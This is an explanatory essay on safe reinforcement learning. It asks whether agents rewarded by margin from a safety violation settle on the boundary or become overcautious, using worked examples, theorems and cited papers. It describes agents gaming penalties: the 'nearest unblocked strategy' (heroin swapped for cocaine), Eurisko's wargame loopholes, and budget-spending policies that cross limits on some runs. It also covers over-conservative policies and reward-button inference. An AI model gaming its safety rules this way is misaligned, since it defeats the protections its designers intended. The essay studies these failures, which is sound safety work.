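# Do Agents Rewarded for Distance from Violation Learn to Skirt the Boundary?

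## What it means to score safety by distance from violation

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical score, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever behaviour scores best. To train it to obey a safety rule as well, designers have to turn the rule into a number. That number can be a pass/fail score, which records only whether the system broke the rule, or a margin, which records how far the system stayed from breaking it. The choice matters because the system may learn to stay just short of a violation, or may keep so far from one that it stops doing its job.

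Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels down an office corridor, past an open stairwell. Its wheels must not cross a yellow line painted along the top of the stairs, and the shortest route runs right beside that line. Under a pass/fail score, a trip gets a penalty of 1 if a wheel crosses the line and 0 if none does, so a trip that clears the line by 5 centimetres gets the same score as one that clears it by 60. If the score is instead the clearance in metres, those two trips score 0.05 and 0.60, and a trip on which a wheel goes 20 centimetres over the line scores −0.20.

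### Policies, rewards and costs

The robot's policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes in the current state, such as position, speed and sensor readings, and outputs an action or probabilities over actions. After each action the environment returns a reward, such as one point for each metre of progress towards the delivery. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over an episode (one run of the task).

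The sum is usually discounted, so a reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm with γ = 0.99, which makes a reward a hundred steps away count about 37% as much as an immediate one. Penalties are discounted too, so a crossing late in a long trip can count less in training than the same crossing at the start, even though it is just as dangerous.

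The standard way to add a safety rule is the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Alongside the reward *r*, the environment returns a second number at each step, the cost *c*, and the problem becomes:

maximise R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, E is an average over the randomness in the policy and the world, and *d* is the cost budget, a limit that a person sets on the expected total safety cost of an episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this as the main formalism for the field and introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks built around it. Safety Gym's default cost at each step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard circle or knocking a fragile vase, and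 0 otherwise. Its successor, described in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), adds speed limits and walls that the robot must not cross.

### The signed margin

From here on, "margin" means a signed number that measures how far a state, trajectory or answer is from violating a rule. A positive margin is safe, a negative one is a violation, and the boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero. Hao's robot arm, for example, has to avoid upright pillars, and its margin for each pillar is the horizontal distance from the tip of the arm to the pillar's centre, minus the pillar's radius.

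Several rules at once need a little more machinery. *IF-CPS* (2026), a paper on tracing a controller's safety failures back to its training examples, writes each rule as gₖ(x) ≤ 0 and takes as its signed distance

m(x) = minₖ [ −gₖ(x) / ‖∇gₖ(x)‖ ]

Dividing by the gradient, which is how steeply gₖ changes as the state changes, converts each rule's own units into a distance. The conversion is exact where the boundary is flat and approximate where it curves. The minimum then picks out the nearest boundary. Without the conversion, the minimum compares margins in different units, which can distort the score. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, score a cart balancing a pole by its "robustness", the temporal-logic name for the margin of a whole trajectory. The cart must stay within 0.1 units of the centre and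 the pole within 12 degrees of vertical, and the score is the smaller of the two margins. The score can therefore never exceed 0.1, however upright the pole stands, because the cart's position margin is at most 0.1.

Plenty of scores that look graded are not margins in this sense. In CRAX, a set of fast simulated tasks from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, some hazards carry a cost that grows as the robot goes deeper into the hazard. Outside the hazard that cost is zero everywhere, so on the safe side it carries no more information than a pass/fail score. Other scores do reward clearance but level off once the system reaches a chosen distance; these are saturating margins. For the delivery robot the differences look like this, with the saturating score levelling off at half a metre:

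| Closest approach to the line | Pass/fail cost | Cost by depth of violation | Signed margin | Saturating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m over | 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.05 m clear | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 m clear | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 m clear | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

### Three boundaries that share a name

Papers on this subject speak freely of "the boundary", and they mean at least three different things by it.

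One kind of boundary is a physical edge, meaning a place, speed or joint angle at which a safe state becomes unsafe. The yellow line and the surface of a pillar are both examples. Distance from such an edge is measured in metres, or in metres per second for a speed limit. The "boundary constraints" that Tomilin and colleagues list among their cost types are costs for leaving a permitted region of the floor.

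Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the word "boundary" to a limit on expected cost. Their constraint boundary is the set of policies whose expected cost C(π) equals the budget *d*, and they measure a policy's position by the residual C(π) − d. A negative residual means that some of the budget is unused. If the best permitted policy has a residual of zero, the limit is an active constraint. They note that the residual is a difference in cost, not a geometric distance. Their boundary-seeking method aims for an expected cost equal to the budget, which need not involve steering the robot towards anything.

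A policy can stay within its cost budget and still break the rule that the budget is meant to enforce. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its cost over an episode averages less than 25. Suppose the delivery robot's controller checks its wheels ten times a second, charges 1 for every check that finds a wheel over the line, and has an average budget of 25 per trip. A robot that exactly meets this budget satisfies the constraint, but on an average trip it breaks the building's rule at 25 checks, or for two and a half seconds. The average also doesn't show how the violations are spread across trips. The robot might cross the line briefly on every trip, or make nine clean trips out of ten and spend 25 seconds over the line on the tenth. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) raises the related worry that, when costs can be negative, low costs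 at most steps can offset one huge and dangerous cost, leaving a small total.

Some rules cannot work as budgets because a single mistake is final. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only above a stable surface. They therefore study constraints that must hold at every step, of the form cₜ ≤ w for all *t*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common formulations, including the cumulative budget, the per-step limit and the chance constraint, which caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode.

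The formulations are connected because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per trip therefore guarantees that at most one trip in a hundred includes a crossing, while a budget of 25 gives no such guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this link by assigning a penalty of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, where T+1 is the number of steps and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. Holding the expected total penalty at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, so the probability of any violation is also at most δ. Some policies that meet the probability target would still fail the budget. The paper also gives a graded version of the penalty, never lower than the pass/fail one, that encourages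 the system to stay away from the boundary.

The remaining boundary is the cutoff of a judge or classifier. Often nobody can write down the unsafe set, so a trained model estimates it. Zhao and colleagues describe one such method for robots, in which a neural network (the safety critic) estimates the risk of each action the policy proposes, and the system resamples until the estimate falls below a threshold. For a language model in training, the estimate may come from a second language model that rates each answer for harmfulness, with answers above some rating counting as violations. Distance from the boundary is then the number of rating points between an answer and the cutoff. It measures how confidently the judge passed the answer, which matches distance from actual harm only to the extent that the judge is accurate. Zhao and colleagues note that an imperfect critic weakens any safety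 guarantee that relies on it.

### Three uses of a margin

Designers can use the same margin in different ways, and these create such different incentives that "rewarded for distance" is too vague a description to predict how an agent will behave.

The designer can maximise the margin alone. Kapoor and colleagues' controller, for example, searches for the sequence of actions with the highest robustness and has no separate task reward. The rule must therefore specify whatever the system should accomplish. A delivery robot whose only objective is distance from the stairwell could score very well by never leaving the mail room.

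More often, the margin is a penalty or bonus added to a task reward. Hao's arm is rewarded for reaching its goal and penalised for being near the pillars. The penalty is greatest at a pillar's surface, falls to a quarter of that 4 centimetres out, and is zero from 8 centimetres onwards. Hao points out that if only collisions were penalised, the reward would not vary with clearance anywhere outside the pillar. A weight sets how much clearance counts relative to progress. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot work out in advance which weight will produce the level of safety they want. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

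The last option is to impose the margin as a limit. The delivery robot earns reward only for deliveries, but any policy that brings it within, say, 30 centimetres of the line is not allowed. Clearance beyond 30 centimetres earns nothing. Ray and colleagues defend limits on the ground that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A limit can also include an unstated margin. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) notes that constraints may already include some slack because the people who wrote them made them tighter than strictly necessary.

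A limit and a penalty can look much alike in training code. The popular Lagrangian methods, which Stooke and colleagues set out to improve, maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), raising the weight λ while C(π) is above the limit d and lowering it while C(π) is below. At any given moment the agent faces an ordinary penalty, but the size of that penalty follows from the limit, whereas in a fixed-penalty method the designer has to guess it.

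What the limit applies to also matters. Hao observes that constrained methods usually limit an expected cost, typically a count of collisions, and that the constraint accounts for clearance only if someone designs the cost to include it. If the cost only records pass or fail, even a hard constraint on it doesn't measure distance from violation.

### Measuring where a policy ends up

Boundary-hugging means settling at or just inside the boundary when safer options exist. Conservatism means that the agent keeps further away than the designer wants and does the task less well as a result. Both describe behaviour, and four measurements can largely establish whether an agent shows either one.

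The most direct measure is the distribution of closest approach, which is the smallest margin at any moment in each episode. An average can hide close passes, since a robot that passes at 2 centimetres half the time and at 2 metres the other half averages about 1 metre. A second measure is the violation rate, as a share of either steps or episodes, and the two can differ widely. Ray and colleagues use the share of steps over the whole of training, so their figure includes accidents during learning. Where there is a budget, the unused part, d − C(π), is a third measure. The last is the task reward given up, compared with the best policy that obeys the same rule or, when nobody knows that policy, with an agent trained to ignore safety. Hao reports a version of this trade-off between safety and task performance using minimum clearance, path length and the share of episodes in which the arm reaches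 its goal without a collision.

These measures can point in opposite directions for the same policy. A delivery robot that always passes 2 centimetres from the yellow line has used none of its budget, so it is as conservative as possible by that measure, even though it stays very close to the physical boundary. Another robot may use its whole budget on one bad trip in ten and keep a metre from the line on the rest. Benchmark rankings can miss this difference. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it, then compare those that meet it on reward and the rate of unsafe steps, without considering clearance. Even a measure of clearance can't show that a policy is conservative until someone specifies how much distance they want.

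### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs can identify the best policy under a given score and establish whether a positive score implies that the system kept the rule. But they apply to the optimal policy, and a neural network that stops improving before reaching it may learn a different one, for reasons that have little to do with the score.

Simulated training shows what an agent ends up learning, and it lets a researcher change the score while holding everything else fixed, which is the cleanest way to identify what causes a behaviour. But results vary between runs. Tomilin and colleagues repeated their training with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side; with five, it extended 22%. On two tasks the first three runs agreed by chance, which made the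 interval falsely narrow. Simulators also omit details of the real world; Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by practical robotics problems rather than exact simulations of them. Tests on physical robots, including those with control barrier functions (which limit how quickly a machine may use up its remaining margin), include sensor error and delay, but usually involve far fewer trials.

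A training experiment that replaces a language model's pass/fail safety score with a graded one can show how the change affects the model's answers, though the result includes the errors of the judge that evaluated them. Measurements of released models, such as how often they refuse requests that their developers' policies allow, cover the systems people use. But developers combine many kinds of training before a release and seldom publish the full details, so a refusal rate can show where a model starts refusing but not which training score caused it to refuse there.

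## Theory: where the best policy sits under each scoring rule

Suppose an agent picks its distance x from a hazard, anywhere between −5 and 5. This distance is the margin, and the boundary is the hazard's physical edge at x = 0. Each unit of distance lowers the task reward by 1, so the task reward is −x. With no safety score, the agent does best at x = −5, as far over the boundary as it can go, and earns 5. Depending on its form, a safety score can move the best choice to the boundary, to a sensible distance from it, or to x = 5, or it can leave the best choice at −5.

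### Pass/fail penalties

Under a rule that deducts 20 points for any violation, the best safe choice is x = 0, which earns 0. The best unsafe choice is still x = −5, which now earns 5 − 20 = −15. The agent therefore settles at x = 0, exactly on the boundary, because moving further back reduces task reward without any offsetting gain. Raising the penalty to 20,000 doesn't change this, but if the penalty is below 5, the agent does better by accepting it and moving to x = −5.

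In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that such a threshold exists much more generally. Their result covers systems without randomness in which failure, once unavoidable, occurs within some fixed time. Every such system has a finite penalty above which every optimal controller is safe and earns as much as any safe controller can. Larger penalties do no harm in theory, though very large ones can make training unstable.

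The minimum penalty can be high because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off, so it has a reason to drive over the ledge. With the settings they plot, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five.

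The task reward matters just as much. In another of the paper's simulations, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it earns reward only for reaching its target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. When it earns the same reward for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty has to reach 111, because the satellite can collect reward even after failure has become certain. These results are for exact optimal controllers. The paper does not determine whether a finite penalty also works for neural networks, which only approximate them.

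### What noise does to the buffer

An agent that can't control its position exactly has a reason to keep back from the line even under a pass/fail score. Suppose it aims for x and lands at x plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. Its chance of a violation is Φ(−x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its expected score is −x − 20Φ(−x/σ). Setting the derivative to zero gives

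(20/σ) φ(x/σ) = 1, so x = σ √(2 ln(20 / (σ√(2π))))

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The left side of the first equation is the expected penalty that one more unit of distance would save, and the right side is what that unit costs. With σ = 0.5 the agent aims for x ≈ 1.18 and violates the rule about 0.9% of the time. With σ = 0.1 it aims for x ≈ 0.30.

The size of the buffer depends far more on the noise than on the penalty. At σ = 0.5, making the penalty ten times larger increases the buffer only from 1.18 to 1.59. A buffer learned at one noise level can therefore be too small if the noise rises. If σ rose to 0.5, an agent that had learned to stay 0.30 away at σ = 0.1 would violate the rule about 28% of the time, and an agent trained in a noiseless simulator, where it learned to sit at x = 0, would violate it half the time.

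Many popular training algorithms encourage randomness by rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. A weight called the temperature scales this bonus. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found that the bonus, combined with a penalty for failure, moves policies away from the boundary. In their grid world, an agent walks past a cliff and loses 1 point per move until it reaches the far side. Only three of the four moves are safe in a square beside the cliff, so a safe policy has an entropy of at most ln 3 there, compared with ln 4 in the open. The agent therefore takes a longer route through squares with more safe moves, and the detour widens as the temperature rises.

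They saw the same effect with a simulated pendulum. The agent received more reward the closer it held the pendulum to a 40-degree lean, where the motor was too weak to stop it falling, and received a penalty of 90 if the pendulum passed 90 degrees. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright. The researchers then tested each policy under outside disturbances, using only its most likely action at each step. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances.

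Too much randomness in training can make a policy too cautious. On a one-legged hopping robot, high temperatures sometimes produced a policy that stood still and collected the reward for not falling over. If the penalty stays fixed, raising the temperature can also make the policy less safe, because the bonus for trying every action eventually outweighs the penalty for the fatal ones. So randomness can create a buffer without a margin score, but the designer has to tune it against the penalty.

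### One slope against another

If a bonus for distance replaces the pass/fail penalty, the best position depends on the bonus's weight. A bonus of 0.5x makes the total score −0.5x. Moving away from the hazard still lowers the score, though half as fast as before, so the agent crosses the boundary and goes to −5. A bonus of 1.5x makes the total 0.5x, so the agent goes to 5, as far as possible from both the hazard and its task. At a weight of exactly 1, every position scores the same. All these bonuses reward distance from violation at every point, but none gives the agent a reason to stop near the boundary, on either side.

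The agent stops in between only if the score's slope changes with distance. With a smooth margin score f(x), the agent keeps moving away while f rises faster than the task reward falls, and stops where f′(x) = 1. A logarithmic bonus, ln x, has slope 1/x, so the agent stops at x = 1. Crossing the line is never worthwhile under this bonus, because ln x falls to minus infinity there. A squared penalty of 2(1 − x)², charged only when the agent is closer than distance 1, shrinks at a rate of 4(1 − x) as the agent moves away. The agent therefore stops at x = 0.75, a quarter of a unit inside the zone the designer wanted clear.

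Under a saturating margin, such as a bonus of 1.5x that stops rising at x = 1, the agent goes to x = 1 and stays there, because the slope of the bonus is 1.5 up to that point and zero beyond it. The agent stayed at the line under the pass/fail penalty for the same reason. In effect the designer has moved the line outwards by one unit, which is a good outcome if one unit is enough clearance.

The table repeats each calculation for a task in which a unit of distance costs 3 instead of 1.

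| Safety score added to the task reward | Best x if distance costs 1 per unit | Best x if distance costs 3 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −5 |
| −20 for a violation, no noise | 0 | 0 |
| −20 for a violation, noise of 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| −20 for a violation, noise of 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| 0.5x | −5 | −5 |
| 1.5x | 5 | −5 |
| ln x | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5x, capped at x = 1 | 1 | −5 |
| −2(1 − x)² when x is below 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

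When the task reward is steeper, the pass/fail penalty still keeps the agent at the line, but the capped bonus, which had kept it a full unit away, lets it go all the way across. A graded score is therefore safer only if its slope is steeper than the task reward's over the stretch that the designer wants to keep clear. The logarithm always meets this condition close to the line, because its slope there has no upper limit. The squared penalty's slope at the line is 4, so the agent would cross if the task reward's slope were above 4.

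In real tasks, staying clear of a hazard is harder in some places than in others. A delivery robot can keep its distance from a stairwell in an open lobby by travelling a few extra centimetres, but on a narrow landing it may have to pass close to the edge or turn back. A linear bonus with one fixed weight can be too strong in the lobby and too weak on the landing. If the designer multiplies the task and clearance scores, as some developers do with helpfulness and safety when they train language models, the amount of task score worth giving up for more clearance also varies. An agent that makes many moves has a margin at each one, so the best policy also depends on how the designer combines those margins over time.

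Designers can keep the pass/fail penalty and add a margin bonus. With a penalty of 20 and no noise, a bonus of 0.5x leaves the agent at x = 0. With noise of 0.5, the bonus moves the agent from x = 1.18 to x = 1.32, as doubling the penalty would.

Noise has the opposite effect under the capped bonus without a penalty. An agent aiming for x = 1 would land beyond the cap half the time and earn nothing for the extra distance, so the average slope of its bonus at that aim would be only 0.75. At σ = 0.5, the agent therefore aims for about x = 0.78 and violates the rule about 6% of the time.

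The agent receives each of these scores alongside a task reward. An agent that maximised only the margin would go to x = 5. If the designer instead required x ≥ 0.3 and rewarded only the task, the agent would settle at exactly 0.3.

### Penalties that begin at the limit

The squared penalty in the table keeps the agent on the safe side only because it starts one unit before the line. If it started at the line, with a value of 2x² for negative x, the agent would settle at x = −0.25. A squared penalty has zero slope where it starts, so even a small task incentive to go further moves the agent past that point. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) describes the same problem when the constraint is a required probability of staying safe, where a small penalty weight always leaves serious violations and a large one makes training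 oscillate.

A penalty proportional to the violation can hold the agent at the limit. If the agent loses κ for each unit past the line, its best choice is x = 0 for any κ above 1. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) both prove a general version, in which a linear penalty has the same solutions as a hard limit if its weight is at least the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the extra reward per unit that the agent could earn if the limit were slightly looser. In the example the multiplier is 1, but a weight of exactly 1 leaves every position from −5 to 0 tied, so in practice the weight should be higher.

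A squared penalty does no harm if a multiplier already holds the policy at the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds one to a Lagrangian method as a correction that applies only while the policy's expected cost is over budget. The correction brings the policy back within budget sooner, and it leaves the solutions unchanged because both the penalty and its slope are zero at the limit. The method never rewards clearance, since the correction vanishes once the policy is within budget. The paper derives the correction from a "shortest signed distance to the safety boundary", but this distance is between settings of the policy's parameters.

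The logarithmic bonus also has a counterpart in optimisation, the log barrier. *IPO* (2019) adds a log barrier with weight 1/t to a policy's objective, as a smooth substitute for a rule that gives zero when the policy meets its cost limit and minus infinity otherwise. The substitute gets closer to that rule as t grows. In the one-dimensional example, a bonus of (ln x)/t puts the agent at x = 1/t, which is 0.05 for t = 20 and 0.02 for t = 50. The agent loses exactly 1/t of reward by staying there, which is consistent with the general bound in Vandenberghe's lecture slides *Barrier method* (2013), where the barrier lowers the objective of a linear problem with m constraints by at most m/t.

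Milosevic and colleagues regard that loss as a bias to remove. Their algorithm lets each update use a set fraction of the remaining cost budget before a linear penalty applies, so the policy can approach the limit in ever smaller steps and end up on it. But the gap they call bias is also a safety buffer, and removing it makes sense only if the limit already includes all the clearance the system needs.

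### Why the best permitted policy spends its whole budget

Fan and colleagues give a general theorem for the case where the limit is a cost budget. It applies to constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and allows every stationary policy, meaning every rule that chooses actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. If at least one policy meets the budget *d*, and every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds it, then every policy that earns the most reward within the budget has an expected cost of exactly *d*.

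The proof describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in ρ because each is the sum, over all states and actions, of ρ(s, a) times the reward or cost, divided by 1 − γ. The set of possible occupancy measures is convex, so a weighted average of any two is the occupancy measure of some policy. In state s, that policy takes action a with probability equal to the averaged ρ(s, a) divided by its total over all actions in s.

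Now suppose that a best permitted policy π\* left some of its budget unspent, so that C(π\*) < d. Let π₀ be a policy with the highest reward when there is no limit. By assumption C(π₀) > d. Also R(π₀) > R(π\*), because otherwise π\* would be a permitted policy with the highest possible reward, and the theorem assumes that there are none. Blend the two occupancy measures, giving π₀ a share q. The blend has reward (1 − q)R(π\*) + qR(π₀), which is higher than R(π\*) for any q above zero. Its cost stays within the budget as long as

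q ≤ (d − C(π\*)) / (C(π₀) − C(π\*))

and the right-hand side is positive. So there is a permitted policy that beats π\*, which contradicts the assumption that π\* was the best.

The one-dimensional agent illustrates this. Its choices of x are limited to multiples of 0.1 to keep them finite, each violation has a cost of 1, and the expected cost per run can be at most 0.1. Always choosing x = 0 gives a cost of 0 and a reward of 0, while always choosing x = −5 gives a cost of 1 and a reward of 5. The best permitted policy chooses −5 on one run in ten and 0 on the other nine, for an average reward of 0.5. Its expected cost is exactly at the budget's limit, and it goes as far past the physical edge as possible on a tenth of its runs because a pass/fail cost is the same at any depth.

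Randomising like this is typical of problems with an active budget. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the general form, a "split" policy that is deterministic except in one state, where it mixes two actions in the proportion that makes the cost equal the budget.

#### The price of the budget

The Lagrange multiplier λ works as a price on the budget. In the example λ = 5, since each extra 0.01 of budget adds 0.05 to the best average reward. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, give conditions under which a suitable multiplier exists. For this problem the main one is that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The highest reward under the limit then equals the highest penalised score without it:

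R(π\*) = max over π of [R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)] ≥ R(π\*) − λ(C(π\*) − d) ≥ R(π\*)

The last step holds because λ is never negative and C(π\*) is at most *d*. The two ends of the chain are equal, so λ(C(π\*) − d) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that π\* uses the whole budget *d* whenever λ is positive.

Even the right fixed penalty won't make an agent keep to a limit on violations. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of 5 per violation, x = −5 earns 5 − 5 = 0, the same as x = 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer violating the rule never, always or on one run in ten. With a slightly smaller penalty it violates the rule every time, and with a slightly larger one it stops altogether. Massiani and colleagues (2021) give a similar two-action example and conclude that fixed penalties suit a rule that allows no risk but not one that allows a little. Lagrangian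 methods keep adjusting the penalty instead. Belouadah and colleagues describe how the penalty then lags behind the policy, which behaves unsafely while the penalty is low and too cautiously once it has grown large.

#### Unused budget and the theorem's limits

A policy that stops short of the budget isn't always wasting reward. Fan and colleagues give a condition for when it is. Let g_r and g_c be the directions in the policy's parameters that raise reward and cost fastest. If these point broadly the same way, a small step that spends a fraction β of the unused budget |δ| raises reward by about

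β |δ| ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

and leaves the policy within its limit, provided the unused amount is small enough for a straight-line approximation to hold. With 10 units unused, half of them spent and a gradient ratio of 0.2, the gain is about 1 point of reward. If the two directions are at right angles or opposed, spending more of the budget in this way brings no such gain.

The theorem also depends on its assumption that the task conflicts with the rule. If the delivery robot's best route runs nowhere near the stairs, its best policy is already within budget and may use little of it. It also matters whether the agent can randomise. If the one-dimensional agent has to pick one x and keep to it, any violation has an expected cost of 1, ten times the budget, so it chooses x = 0 and uses none of the budget.

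The theorem doesn't automatically apply to neural networks, because it relies on blending occupancy measures, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't in general blend their behaviour. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds when the network can represent a policy that earns as much reward as the best permitted policy of any kind. Even then, training can get stuck at a worse policy well inside the limit, so they designed their boundary-seeking method and tried it on a simulated navigation task.

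### The nearest unblocked strategy

An older argument from AI alignment predicts the same kind of behaviour without any cost budget. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose decision rule ranks some harmful plan highest. If its programmers add a penalty to exclude that plan, the next-best plan may be a close variant that just escapes the penalty. In the main example, an AI that maximises human happiness plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. After further penalties, it turns to researching unlisted drugs, paying humans to administer heroin, and advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. The one-dimensional agent under a pass/fail penalty is a simple case of this. It prefers position −5, and when the penalty rules that out, it moves to 0, the nearest position the penalty doesn't cover.

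According to Arbital, the problem is likely only when three conditions hold. First, the AI searches for any plan that achieves its goal, so whatever made the banned plan attractive also makes similar plans attractive. Second, there are too many similar plans for anyone to list, unlike in noughts and crosses, where a designer can check every square. Third, the designers can't specify exactly what they value. Chess programs don't meet this last condition because the rules define a win precisely.

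At least one real case long predates modern reinforcement learning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, his program that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules to slow these swaps, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

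Safe reinforcement learning routinely combines a task reward with penalties for listed hazards. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximise something apart from a list of exceptions, because the design is obviously hopeless. That may be right for an AI with a goal as broad as human happiness. The justification in safe reinforcement learning is that the tasks are narrow and the hazards measurable, so Arbital's second and third conditions apply less strongly, though they still apply.

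A margin score can help because it penalises strategies close to the banned one as well as the banned strategy itself. As in the one-dimensional example, the margin score has to rise faster with distance than the task reward falls. Greater distance also has to mean less harm. If the happiness-maximising AI were scored on how many milligrams of heroin it stayed below some limit, switching to cocaine would earn the maximum score. In the LessWrong post, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and, once it has a rule against breaking white vases, breaks a blue one. A margin based on how far a vase's colour is from white would favour breaking black vases. Measuring the distance between the robot's arm and the nearest vase of any colour would protect them all, provided this score outweighed the reward for cleaning quickly.

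The post suggests having the AI infer the general rule behind specific prohibitions. One commenter adds that an AI that is unsure about its reward function, and expects similar actions to have similar penalties, would avoid anything close to a heavily penalised action. The earlier noise calculation supports this. If the agent knows its own position but is uncertain where the line is, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same formula applies and the agent stays 1.18 units back even under a pass/fail penalty.

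Another commenter points out that this relies on the intended rule being the simplest one that fits the AI's experience. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if people deliver the reward by pressing a button, the simplest explanation may be that reward comes from button presses, in which case caution about the wrong rule won't protect anyone.

Arbital's remedy is to approve strategies in advance and keep the AI within the approved set, rather than ban some strategies and allow everything else. The approved set also has a boundary, and an agent whose task favors actions outside the set would still settle on the edge nearest to what it would otherwise have done. But the approved set would exclude harmful strategies that nobody had thought of, which would be allowed under a list of bans.

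## Theory: the worst moment or an average of all moments

The agent in the one-dimensional example picks one distance and keeps it, but a delivery robot's clearance changes throughout its trip, so a designer who rewards clearance has to combine hundreds of margins into one score. The obvious choices are the smallest margin and the average. They reward different behaviour, and most of the scores researchers have proposed fall between them.

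### Signal temporal logic

Much of this work uses signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the clearance from the line is at least zero". A designer combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and applies them over a stated interval with "always" or "eventually". The delivery robot's rule might be to always stay clear of the yellow line from 0 to 60 seconds, and to eventually be inside the mail room within the same 60 seconds. Another operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment a second comes true.

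At first, a rule like this could only be true or false of a trajectory. In 2009 Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed graded values for a related language called metric temporal logic. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, then showed how to compute real-valued scores efficiently for a recorded trajectory. The resulting number is the trajectory's robustness, ρ. These min-based rules build it up from the parts of the formula, starting from a margin function h:

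| Rule | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always φ, from a to b | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually φ, from a to b | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |

*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) gives an example in which a quantity takes the values 11, 6 and 7 and must eventually lie between 5 and 10. The margin at each moment is the smaller of the quantity's distance above 5 and its distance below 10, which gives −1, 1 and 2. Because the rule says "eventually", the robustness is the largest of these margins, 2.

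### What a positive score guarantees

Robustness is sound. If it is positive, the trajectory satisfied the rule, and if it is negative, the trajectory broke it. The size of the number is informative too. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that robustness is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change to the trajectory can only change the score by a proportionate amount. If each margin h changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, then for any two trajectories x and y

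|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ L · maxₜ ‖x(t) − y(t)‖

This holds because the minimum or maximum of a list can't change by more than the entry that changes most. With clearance in metres, L is 1. A trip with a robustness of 0.6 therefore stays legal if something displaces the robot by less than 60 centimetres at every moment. An average clearance of 0.6 doesn't guarantee this.

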